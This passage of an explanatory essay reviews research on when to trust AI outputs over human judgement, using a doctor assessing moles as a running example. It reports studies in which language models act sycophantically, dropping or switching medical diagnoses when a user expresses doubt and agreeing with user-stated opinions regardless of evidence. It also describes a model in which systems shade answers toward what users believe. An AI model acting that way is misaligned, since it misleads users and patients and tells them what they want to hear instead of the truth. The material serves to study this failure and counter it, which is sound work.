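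The two models in the study that people can use for free in popular chatbots did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a close but wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, Claude never adopted it and GPT did 2.8% of the time. However, in conversations about a close but wrong diagnosis, GPT changed its leading diagnosis 41.5% of the time, often to one the patient hadn't mentioned.

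Models also changed their answers when a simulated patient expressed doubt without suggesting a diagnosis. This changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the ways of arguing for a particular one. So a user who says "I'm not convinced" and then gets a different answer has learned little about whether the first answer was wrong. Some changes may have been reasonable, since many of the cases were hard and the models' first diagnoses were often uncertain, but the patient had given no new symptoms to justify them.

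The user's wording also affects accuracy. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, put about 42,000 factual questions with one-word or one-phrase answers to 14 models. Adding that "we think" a wrong answer is right lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points, to 28%. Attributing the wrong answer to an expert lowered accuracy by 16 points. Whether users claimed to be experts themselves made little difference. Wrong opinions affected larger models less, but every model was more accurate when the user suggested the right answer than when they suggested a wrong one.

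*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (Parikh, 2026) tested 106 models on personal choices, such as what to name a cat or which job to take. The models could answer only yes or no. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" before asking whether it was the better name, agreement rose by 24 percentage points on average, and it rose in 105 of the models. Adding "right?" to the suggestion often lowered agreement in newer models, but those models still agreed more with a choice the user had simply stated.

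Parikh also found that "maybe?" drew more agreement than "right?" in nearly every model. Seo and colleagues found the reverse for factual questions, where opinions that users said they were unsure of had the least influence. The difference may be because either of two names could be better, while a factual question has one right answer. A user can't rely on a tentative tone to get an impartial answer.

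### Why sycophancy happens and what it does to beliefs

Training is one cause of sycophancy, since people who rate models' answers tend to prefer the ones that agree with them. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, suggest another, related to how users treat surprising outputs. In their mathematical model, a company wants its AI system to look as reliable on the user's topic as it is on the topics the company advertises. A well-informed system will often give answers far from what the user expected, so the company can make a less well-informed system look more reliable by exaggerating its answers.

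If the user checks surprising answers often enough compared with unsurprising ones, exaggeration starts to hurt the company, which does better to move some answers towards what she already believes. If she checks all answers at the same rate, this reason for sycophancy disappears, but some exaggeration remains. The model shows why a user who checks only what surprises her may be encouraging the errors she is least likely to notice, though it doesn't show that any company behaves like this.

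*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports an experiment on how agreeable evidence affects beliefs, in which 557 people tried to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6 and guessed the rule, and then a chatbot running GPT-5.1 supplied further examples. The real rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "even numbers going up by two" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both that guess and the real rule. If the chatbot chose 8-10-12 because it fitted the person's guess, the example gives them no reason to be more confident in that guess.

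| How the chatbot chose its examples | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| At random from sets of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| With instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% |

Without special instructions, the chatbot suppressed discovery and inflated confidence about as much as when the researchers made it confirm people's guesses. Its examples could all be true and still mislead, because participants didn't know how it had chosen them.

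Knowing about sycophancy helps, but it may not be enough. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who discussed a yes-or-no question with a chatbot for up to 100 rounds. The users applied Bayes' rule perfectly but assumed that the chatbot was impartial. They almost never became 99% sure of something false when the chatbot was impartial, but half of them did when it always chose the claim that best supported their latest opinion.

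Limiting the chatbot to facts made this less common but didn't prevent it, because the chatbot could still choose which facts to mention. In another version, users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and revised their beliefs about both the question and the chatbot, as the doctor did with her classifier. These users were misled less often, but still more often than users with an impartial chatbot.

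Results from real people are less alarming. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 participants questions from a set of 30, including how to invest money and how the stock market would perform. Participants said which way they were leaning, and a random selection then talked to a chatbot. It gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Even so, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had talked to the chatbot than if they hadn't. The chatbot also made people slightly more accurate on questions with a correct answer.

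Conlon and Schwardmann found that instructing the chatbot to be more sycophantic made people's views converge less, but didn't make them diverge. They suggest that users expect some flattery and allow for it. Unlike the chatbot in the worst simulations, theirs still gave people some arguments against their own view. People who rarely used AI tools converged less, which may be because they were less used to sycophancy. A short conversation about an investment is also very different from weeks of discussing the same suspicion.

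### Asking without revealing one's view

The simplest precaution is to ask a question instead of stating an opinion. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) presented the same content to three models in different forms, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?" and "Al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta". Other language models scored the answers for sycophancy, which was close to zero after questions and much higher after statements, especially those that expressed a firm conviction. Having a model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. Because the topics were debatable, the study measured sycophancy rather than accuracy.

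A doctor could therefore ask "What are the most likely explanations for this mole, and what would distinguish them?" instead of "This looks benign, doesn't it?" She should describe what she sees before giving her conclusion. "Seven millimetres wide, darker than three months ago, with an irregular border" is better than "a slightly odd but probably harmless mole". She should also include details that count against her view. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) point out in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* that patients can steer a model by emphasising the symptoms that fit their preferred explanation, as well as by naming it.

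A user who has already given her opinion can start a new conversation, provided the chatbot doesn't carry over what she said in the old one. Or she can ask it to work out what it would have answered if she had suggested the opposite. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that teaching six models to do this brought sycophancy close to zero without making them ignore real evidence. Simply telling them not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes made things worse.

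She can also test the chatbot by asking about the same mole in two separate conversations, saying in one that she suspects melanoma and in the other that she thinks the mole is harmless. If the chatbot agrees with whatever she says she believes, neither answer should change her mind. If it gives the same diagnosis both times, her opinion probably didn't determine the answer, though the diagnosis could still be wrong.

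## When should a human expert's judgement be preferred to the system's?

If a doctor asks a neutral question, her opinion doesn't influence the software's output, but the two may still conflict. Suppose the software returns "benign" for the darkened mole, but she or a dermatologist who has examined the patient suspects melanoma. The software may have the better record on moles in general, but whether to believe it about this one depends on whether the human expert has information the software didn't receive or some way of spotting its mistakes.

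### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Preemption is the view that an authority's verdict should replace a person's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski, its best-known defender, adapted it from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014), she says that I should treat someone as an authority if I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working the matter out myself. Baril notes in *Epistemic Authority*, a review of the book that set out the view, that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities. So the view can apply to software, even if software lacks other qualities people expect of an authority.

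The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose the doctor judges 70% of moles correctly on her own, the software judges 90% correctly, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 moles, they will disagree on 34. The software will be right on 27 of those and the doctor on seven. If she sides with herself in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she will judge 80 of the 100 moles correctly. She will reach 90 only if she sides with the software every time.

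On the total evidence view, the user should weigh the authority's verdict with her other reasons. Jennifer Lackey, who defends this view, suggests that people could beat the authority's record by following it except when they are certain it is wrong. Suppose the doctor is certain in eight of the 34 disagreements. If she is right in five of those, her total rises from 90 to 92. If she is right in only two, it falls to 86. Hexsel, in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, doubts that laypeople can do this well, because they are often certain of things that are false, and this certainty often comes from knowing too little about the subject.

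Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption, points out that someone who disagrees with an authority can also suspend judgement, which avoids a false belief but risks missing a true one. Zagzebski replies that an authority can also call a question inconclusive, so a person will still do best to believe when the authority believes and suspend judgement when the authority does. But she accepts that someone who minds false beliefs more than missing true ones has a reason to suspend judgement more often.

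### What preemption leaves the user

A standard objection to preemption is that it seems to require people to believe anything an authority tells them. If a trusted physician prescribes 4,000 pills an hour, the patient should surely refuse. Zagzebski answers that the patient can stop regarding the physician as an authority. Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, thinks this answer fails if the patient's only grounds for doing so are his own medical beliefs. The physician's verdict was supposed to replace those beliefs, so they can't count against it.

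Grundmann and Jan Constantin defend a narrower version of preemption. In Hexsel's reconstruction of their argument, a layperson learns how confident an expert is in a claim, then gives extra weight to evidence the expert has already considered. Her confidence will then differ at least slightly from the expert's. But she has reason to think that the expert collected and weighed the evidence better than she can. It would therefore be irrational for her to replace the expert's level of confidence with one she has reason to think is less accurate.

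Constantin and Grundmann treat the expert's verdict as a source-sensitive defeater, which is a reason not to rely on evidence from a particular source. In this case the source is the layperson's own assessment. Grundmann compares her to someone who sees red objects and then learns that a red light is shining on them. The objects' appearance is no longer evidence of their colour, however vividly red they look.

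This version of preemption lets a layperson use evidence that doesn't depend on the expert's special methods. If a physician prescribed more pills than anyone could swallow, a patient could reject the advice without knowing any medicine. Similarly, if a doctor sees that her thumb covers half the mole in the photograph, she can disregard the system's "benign" result without knowing any dermatology.

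Someone who defers to a source can also still use evidence about whether it is trustworthy. Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* objects that preemption could leave people defenceless against experts who exploit them. In one of its cases, a gynaecologist assaults patients and assures them that the procedure is standard. Hexsel replies that a patient who already has reason to think the gynaecologist is lying has no good reason to believe he is sincere, so preemption doesn't apply.

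Finally, an expert's verdict doesn't replace evidence that the expert has probably overlooked. Grundmann thinks this exception rarely matters with human experts, who have usually considered whatever a layperson could tell them. It matters much more with software. If a mole has darkened since spring, a classifier that receives only one photograph has no information about the change, so even a preemptionist would let the doctor take it into account.

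The two views still disagree about evidence that the software did receive, such as the irregular border in the photograph. Preemptionists think the doctor should give no weight to her own reading of the border. This is good advice for a patient with no training, but less convincing for a dermatologist, whose reading may be about as good as the software's. The advice also assumes that the software uses the border well, which a good record shows only for moles like those in the test. For example, a classifier that learned to detect ink rings received all the relevant evidence but relied on the wrong part of it.

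In his book *Expert Authority and the Limits of Critical Thinking*, Grundmann (2026) extends his earlier defence of preemption. He answers ten common challenges to it and argues that deferring to experts is compatible with thinking for oneself.

### Lange's conditions for withholding deference

Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the usual objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI system. Users who know a system's impressive record may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. They also see fewer signs of failure than they would in a person, who may hesitate or contradict herself. And a doctor who sets aside her own reasons in favour of an opaque verdict gets no other reasons in return. Christoph Jäger raised a similar worry about human authorities in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015).

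Lange proposes that users defer by default to a system that has demonstrated its superiority, but withhold or revisit that deference in four situations:

| Situation | Example |
|---|---|
| The case lies outside the system's validated domain | The patient is a child, and researchers tested the software only on adults |
| There is evidence of bias or recurring errors | The software has wrongly flagged most of the warty growths the doctor has photographed |
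| A comparably reliable person or system disagrees | An experienced dermatologist suspects melanoma |
| The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider | The mole has darkened since spring |

Lange presents this as a total evidence view. In practice it is close to Constantin and Grundmann's version of preemption, since a user who is in none of these situations simply defers, and their exceptions cover many of the same situations. Lange thinks few current systems will easily qualify for this default deference, although some narrowly focused medical imaging systems come close.

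The conditions give the doctor a useful checklist, but they don't settle what she should believe afterwards. The last one is especially easy to meet, because she nearly always knows something about a patient that isn't in the photograph. If she refused to defer to the software every time, she would lose most of its benefit. With a chatbot, she can add the missing fact and ask again, as Lange also suggests. With a classifier that accepts only photographs, she has to judge for herself whether the fact is strong enough to change the answer.

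### When overriding an output raises accuracy

A user who overrides the system on a yes-or-no question corrects the output if it was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. Overriding therefore raises accuracy only if more than half of the overridden outputs are wrong.

Suppose the user overrides whenever she notices some warning sign, such as a feeling that the output doesn't fit the patient. If r is the share of outputs that are right, then:

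change in accuracy = (1 − r) × P(sign, if output is wrong) − r × P(sign, if output is right)

This is positive only if:

P(sign, if output is wrong) ÷ P(sign, if output is right) > r ÷ (1 − r)

The better the system, the more selective the warning sign has to be:

| Outputs that are right | How many times as common the sign must be among wrong outputs |
|---|---|
| 70% | More than 2.3 |
| 80% | More than 4 |
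| 90% | More than 9 |
| 95% | More than 19 |
| 99% | More than 99 |

Suppose the software is right about 900 of 1,000 moles, and the doctor feels uneasy about 5% of its right outputs and 30% of its wrong ones. Her unease is six times as common when the software is wrong, so it is evidence of an error. But she feels uneasy about 45 right outputs and only 30 wrong ones. If she overrides all 75, her accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%. When she feels uneasy, she should lower her confidence in the output from 90% to 60%, and perhaps look for more evidence, but she shouldn't switch to the opposite answer.

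An expert's disagreement is also a warning sign. A dermatologist who is right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the software's, disagrees with 20% of its right outputs and 80% of its wrong ones. She is therefore four times as likely to disagree when the software is wrong. That isn't enough to justify overriding software that is right 90% of the time, because it is right nine times as often as it is wrong. If she is also right 90% of the time, she is nine times as likely to disagree when the software is wrong, so when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. If nothing else distinguishes them, the user should believe whichever has the better record on such cases.

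The test is stricter when there are more than two possible answers, because a doctor who rightly rejects the software's diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. If her replacement is right only half of the time when the software was wrong, two thirds of the diagnoses she overrides must be wrong for her to correct as many errors as she introduces.

The doctor also needs to know how accurate this kind of output is, rather than how accurate all outputs are. In the practice described earlier, where 2% of lesions were malignant, 882 of the 884 "benign" outputs were right. A warning sign would justify believing "malignant" instead only if it were more than 441 times as common among the wrong "benign" outputs as among the right ones. Suppose half of the melanomas the software clears have darkened recently, compared with 2% of the harmless moles it clears. Darkening would then raise the chance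 of melanoma from about 0.2% to about 5%. The doctor should still believe the mole is probably harmless, but she may well refer the patient.

### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on whether "clinical" or "statistical" prediction works better. In clinical prediction, an expert combines the facts of a case in her head, while statistical prediction combines them using a fixed rule, as a modern classifier does. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) credits Meehl with making this a central question in applied psychology.

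Meehl found about 20 studies that compared experts' judgement with statistical methods on matters such as how patients would respond to treatment. The statistical method did at least as well as the experts in every one. Pollock, in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, quotes Meehl's later summary of a meta-analysis that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000. Meehl wrote that experts were more accurate in no more than 5% of its 136 studies. Grove and colleagues themselves reported a slightly higher share. They found experts substantially more accurate in 6% to 16% of studies, depending on the analysis, and formulas substantially more accurate in 33% to 47%. In many of the others, the two did about equally well.

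One advantage of a formula is that it always gives the same symptom the same weight, while a clinician may weigh it differently on Monday and on Friday. This consistency helps even if the weights are only roughly right.

A clinician who ignores a statistical estimate needs a better one. Meehl's critics objected that every patient is unique. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular one doesn't necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. That is true if someone knows more about him, but otherwise 80% is the best available estimate.

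Meehl gave the classic example of a person having relevant information that a formula doesn't include. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. If we then learn that he has just broken his leg, any sensible person would disregard the formula's prediction.

A broken leg easily passes the override test. It almost guarantees that the professor will stay at home, anyone can confirm it, and the formula didn't include it. Most of what experts notice is weaker evidence. Suppose a colleague thinks the professor looked tired at lunch. If the professor looks tired on 40% of the days when he stays at home and 20% of the days when he goes out, this observation lowers the probability of a cinema visit only from 90% to about 82%.

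Experts tend to find exceptions to a statistical rule too often. In a 1984 study, Leli and Filskov used such a rule to detect progressive brain dysfunction from patients' test scores, and it classified 83% of new cases correctly. Experienced clinicians who saw the same scores classified 58% correctly. When they also saw the rule's result, they improved to 75%, but they still overrode the rule more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

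These clinicians had no information that the rule lacked, so the study doesn't show how experts perform when they have extra information. Few studies in Grove and colleagues' review favoured the experts, and in most of those the experts had more information than the formula. Research on clinical prediction is therefore strong evidence against overriding a system because an expert interprets the same facts differently, but weaker evidence against overriding it because the expert knows a fact it lacks.

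### When extra information makes judgements worse

Judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial see how a defendant behaves in court and hear what the lawyers argue. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions in New York City with those of an algorithm that used only defendants' ages, current charges and criminal records. Their data covered more than 750,000 defendants.

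The comparison is difficult because nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court if released. Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others, although they handle similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released and had the algorithm choose which of them to jail, until it was jailing as many as stricter judges did. They could then compare the results because they knew what all these people had done after release.

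"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" estimated that a bail algorithm could reduce failures to appear in court by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures to appear. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm put in the riskiest 1%.

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts. Following these predictions would have produced better results than the judges' actual decisions. So when judges departed from their usual practice, perhaps because of something they saw in court, they generally made things worse. They may have treated a defendant's manner as decisive when it was only weak evidence.

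These results come from simulations based on past cases, and judges may have had aims other than getting defendants to return to court, such as sparing someone the loss of a job. The extra information may also have helped some judges, or helped in some kinds of case, even though the averages don't show it.

### Finding the cases where experts add something

Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan, Devavrat Shah and colleagues have developed ways to look for such cases. Their 2023 paper, *Auditing for Human Expertise*, tests whether experts use any information that an algorithm lacks. The test works roughly like this:

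1. Researchers find pairs of patients whose recorded data are the same or nearly so.
2. They measure how well the experts' judgements match what happened to the patients.
3. They swap the two judgements within randomly chosen pairs and measure the match again, and repeat this many times.
4. If the real judgements match the outcomes better than almost all of the swapped versions, the experts must have known something that isn't in the data.

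One study tested whether emergency physicians used information missing from a standard risk score when they decided whether to admit patients with bleeding in the gut. The physicians seemed to do so, even though the score was arguably more accurate than they were overall. An expert who is less accurate than a system can therefore still have useful information that the system lacks.

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024), Alur, Raghavan and Shah look for groups of patients whom no algorithm of a given type can tell apart using the available data. They then check whether experts can still distinguish the patients in each group who have the condition from those who don't. On one X-ray-reading task, radiologists' judgements could improve the algorithm's predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the researchers could identify those patients in advance.

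Even in such a group, the expert's judgement may not be good enough to override the system. The following figures are invented. A dermatologist examines 400 moles that the software scored at 20% and 400 that it scored at 2%:

| Software's score | Malignant among moles she calls malignant | Malignant among moles she calls harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 of 100 (60%) | 20 of 300 (7%) |
| 2% | 4 of 20 (20%) | 4 of 380 (1%) |

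Her judgement adds information in both groups. When the score is 20% and she suspects melanoma, she is right more often than not, so a user should believe her over the software. When the score is 2%, her suspicion raises the chance of melanoma tenfold, but the mole is still probably harmless. A hospital with enough confirmed diagnoses could make a table like this for its own dermatologists that would guide them better than a general rule to trust either the person or the machine.

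### Physicians and language models

Recent comparisons with language models also tend to favour the system, at least when someone has already written the case down. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test by Nori and colleagues on 304 cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. A system built from language models diagnosed between 80% and 85.5% of them correctly, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. However, the journal had chosen the cases because they were hard to diagnose, and the physicians were generalists who couldn't use a search engine or ask a colleague. A patient with an unusual illness would normally see a specialist who could do both.

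In a 2025 study closer to ordinary practice, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model the written records of 79 real patients from a Boston emergency department. Using what was known when patients first arrived, the model gave the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, about two thirds of the time. Two experienced physicians who read the same records did so about half the time. The gap narrowed as the records became more complete.

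Dan Zeltzer and colleagues (2025) studied 461 online urgent-care visits in Los Angeles, in which an AI system questioned patients before they spoke to a physician. Expert reviewers rated the system's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' final decisions optimal in 67.1%. They preferred the system's recommendation in 20.8% of visits and the physician's decision in 11.3%, and rated the two equally in the rest. K Health, which makes the system, funded the study.

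The physicians in Los Angeles could question patients further after the system made its recommendation, and their decisions still received lower ratings on average. But the reviewers found that physicians were better at getting a full history and at adjusting their advice as new facts emerged. If a patient tells the physician something she didn't tell the system, the system's recommendation is based on an incomplete account of her illness, and the system's overall record is a weaker guide to whether to believe it.

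Written cases hide this difficulty because whoever wrote them has already decided which facts matter. Even the emergency records in Boston contained what nurses and doctors had noticed about the patients. The physicians who competed with the model couldn't examine the patients, so the study tested how well they and the model could reason from a record, not who would have obtained the better record. Gathering the facts can matter a lot, since the models in Bean and colleagues' study of the public did far worse when ordinary people had to supply them.

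Current models are considerably stronger than those in these studies, so their advantage on written cases has probably grown. This makes it harder for an expert to justify overriding a model because they would have reasoned differently from the same facts. But a model's greater strength doesn't make up for facts that nobody gave it, such as how a lump feels or whether the patient seems frightened of the person who brought her.

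For moles, whose judgement to prefer also depends on what the user wants to know. A user could reasonably believe PanDerm on whether a lesion is malignant and an experienced dermatologist on what kind of lesion it is, since each did better on those respective questions in the comparison described earlier.

### Does the expert's skill last?

All these comparisons measure what experts can do now. If experts rely on AI for years, their unaided judgement may get worse, and they may become less able to recognise when the system is wrong. Lange hopes his account will reduce this risk, because it requires users to stay alert for reasons not to defer to the system.

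The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks inside the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland before and after their clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before its introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

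Margondai and colleagues raise several objections to interpreting this as a loss of skill. The patients seen before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas. The study didn't report how long the endoscopists spent looking as they withdrew the instrument. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths also didn't fall significantly, which would be surprising if the endoscopists had become much worse at seeing them. An earlier randomised trial found that this type of AI didn't improve detection, which makes it less obvious that doctors would have come to depend on it.

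Later work has not settled the question. In 2026, Margondai and colleagues still describe the field evidence for such losses as one contested study, an analogy with aviation and some small or correlational findings. The aviation research found that pilots who rely on automation largely keep their manual skills but get worse at tracking the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. A doctor needs similar skills to notice a wrong output.

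Margondai and colleagues, however, cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But a calculator is hardly ever wrong, so a student who is slow at long division loses little. A doctor whose software is wrong about one mole in ten needs her own skill to catch those errors.

Even a modest loss of skill could turn helpful overrides into harmful ones. Suppose a dermatologist's doubts are 12 times as common when the software is wrong as when it is right. If the software is right 90% of the time, overriding it when she has doubts makes her more accurate. If her skill declines and that ratio falls to six, overriding it makes her less accurate, though her doubts may still feel just as convincing. A published study of dermatologists who had never used such software would no longer be a good guide to her performance, because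 it would not reflect her loss of skill.

Lange's conditions may not be enough to prevent this. A doctor who defers in 95% of cases gets little practice in judging moles, even if she watches for exceptions. She would get more practice if she wrote down her own diagnosis before seeing each output and later compared both with the pathologist's report. She could do this even if she were a preemptionist and always believed the software in the end.

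An endoscopist would be slow to detect a decline from her own records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the one in the Polish study, she would need results from about 800 procedures before the AI was introduced and another 800 unaided ones afterwards. A hospital that pooled the results of 20 endoscopists would need only about 40 procedures from each of them before and 40 unaided ones after.

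## How should human and system judgements be combined?

A doctor can combine her own opinion about a mole with the software's output, and what she learns depends on whether they agree. Suppose that "malignant" and "benign" are equally likely for moles like this one, that she is right 80% of the time and the software 90%, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 such moles, both will be right on 72 and both wrong on two, so when they agree, the shared answer is about 97% likely to be right. They disagree on the other 26, where the software is right on 18 and the doctor on eight, so the software's answer is about 69% likely to be right.

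With odds, the same calculation works for any base rate. A verdict from the software changes the odds by a factor of 9, and one from the doctor by a factor of 4. If both answer "malignant", the odds of malignancy multiply by 36. In a practice where 2% of moles are malignant, the odds rise from 1:49 to 36:49, a probability of only about 42%.

Without more information, such as how sure she is of her own verdict, the doctor in the first example does best to follow the software whenever they disagree, so she can't be more accurate than it is. But by comparing their verdicts, she learns that the 74 answers they agree on are very likely right and the other 26 are doubtful.

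### When both make the same mistakes

A doctor and a classifier look at the same mole, and a melanoma that resembles a harmless mole may fool them both. The next table keeps their accuracy at 80% and 90% but changes how many of the software's mistakes the doctor also makes:

| Software's mistakes that the doctor shares | How often they agree | Agreed answer is right | Software is right when they disagree |
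|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 74% | 97% | 69% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 75% |
| 80% | 86% | 91% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% | 89% | 100% |

As the doctor and the software share more mistakes, they agree more often, and their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. In the last row, an answer they agree on is slightly less reliable than the software's answers overall, because the doctor agrees with all of the software's mistakes. Nearly constant agreement is therefore not reassuring in itself.

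Correlation neglect is the mistake of treating two sources as independent when they share evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both do and their errors are independent, it is 83.1%. But if the doctor also wrongly flags half of the healthy patients that the system wrongly flags, two flags mean a chance of only about 9%. A doctor who neglected the correlation would still believe it was 83%.

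Amin and colleagues go on to model when correlation neglect makes an AI system harmful. They treat a person's knowledge and the system's as two collections of small clues, some of which are the same. The overlap, λ, is the share of the system's clues that the person already has. Each averages their own clues to estimate some quantity. A person who knew the overlap would count each clue once, and the system's estimate could only help her on average. A person who neglects correlation counts the shared clues twice, and her expected squared error is:

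1/T + 2λτ<sub>A</sub>/T², where T = τ<sub>0</sub> + τ<sub>H</sub> + τ<sub>A</sub>

Here τ<sub>H</sub> and τ<sub>A</sub> are the precision of the human's and the AI system's evidence, and τ<sub>0</sub> is the precision of what everyone knew beforehand. (Precision is one divided by the variance of the errors, so a higher number is better.) The first term is the error she would have if the two sources really were independent. The second is the cost of the overlap. If τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub> are both 1 and two thirds of the system's clues are shared, the formula gives these errors:

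| Precision of the system | Person alone | System alone | Person who sees the system's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

The weak system makes the person's estimate slightly worse, although it has some information that she lacks. With the middle one, she does better than either would alone. The strongest also helps her, but she would do even better to ignore her own estimate and adopt the system's. If less than half of the system's clues overlap with hers, seeing its estimate always helps her. With these values of τ<sub>0</sub> and τ<sub>H</sub>, once the overlap exceeds three quarters, either the person alone or the system alone always does better than the person who sees the system's estimate.

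Amin and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently good system will eventually do better alone than with a person's help, but they assume that people never learn to allow for the overlap. They expect the overlap to depend mainly on the field and to stay roughly the same as models improve, unless the models gain access to new kinds of information. For example, a mole classifier might start to receive earlier photographs of the same patient.

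A doctor can't calculate λ for a mole, but she can ask herself what her opinion is based on. The more her suspicion is based on something visible in the photograph, such as an irregular border, rather than on a recent change in the mole, the less the software's agreement should add to it.

### When the user doesn't know how good the system is

These calculations assume that the user knows how accurate the system is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) consider a user who knows only that the system's predictions have at least some minimum connection with the truth. They look for a way of using the system that is guaranteed to improve her predictions on average, as long as the system meets that minimum.

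A user can combine a system's predictions with her own in a way that is guaranteed to make hers more accurate, provided that her errors and the system's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions. She works out what the system would be expected to predict given her own opinion, then moves her prediction a little in the direction in which the system's actual prediction differs from that. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, the guarantee holds only if the system's predictions are known to be related to the truth strongly enough, or her own judgement is poor enough, to outweigh the shared error. So an expert who knows little about a new system, and suspects that it makes the same mistakes as she does, may be reasonable to give its output little weight, even though it probably contains something useful.

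Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between the errors of people and language models. They used 7,383 human forecasts of events and of economic and other time series, and people's predictions of the results of 43 social-science experiments. The models were GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, which are now well behind the best. The correlation was about 0.96 for the forecasts and 0.22 for the experiments. Some correlation between forecasters is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone who sensibly called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction.

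Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the model to think differently from people, for instance by arguing against the obvious answer. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, a contrarian prompt for the experiments, made the correlation negative. It made the model's own predictions less accurate but slightly improved the combined ones.

### Complementarity

Researchers call the result complementarity, or sometimes synergy, when a person and an AI system together do better than either alone. Formally, if L is the average error on a set of cases, the pair achieves complementarity when:

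L(human with AI) < the smaller of L(human alone) and L(AI alone)

A doctor whose accuracy rises from 80% to 87% with software that is right 90% of the time has benefited from it, but the pair hasn't achieved complementarity, because the software alone would have diagnosed more of her patients correctly.

The largest review of the question, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by about 0.64 standard deviations (measured as Hedges' g). But they did worse than whichever of the person or the system was better alone, by about 0.23.

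The result depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the system, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the system was more accurate, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
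| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the system. Participants who could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones presumably couldn't tell good advice about them from bad either. Showing people the system's explanations or confidence made no significant difference.

On tasks where people chose between fixed options, combinations of human and system did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.27. On tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, combinations did better by an estimated 0.19, but with only 34 results this gain could be due to chance. Individual results varied so much that these averages are poor predictions for any particular product.

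The experiments also predate most of the AI systems that people now use. AI systems have become more accurate since June 2023, so they outperform people more often. If the pattern has held, letting a person make the final decision will now reduce accuracy in more kinds of task than the review found, at least where the person and the system have the same information.

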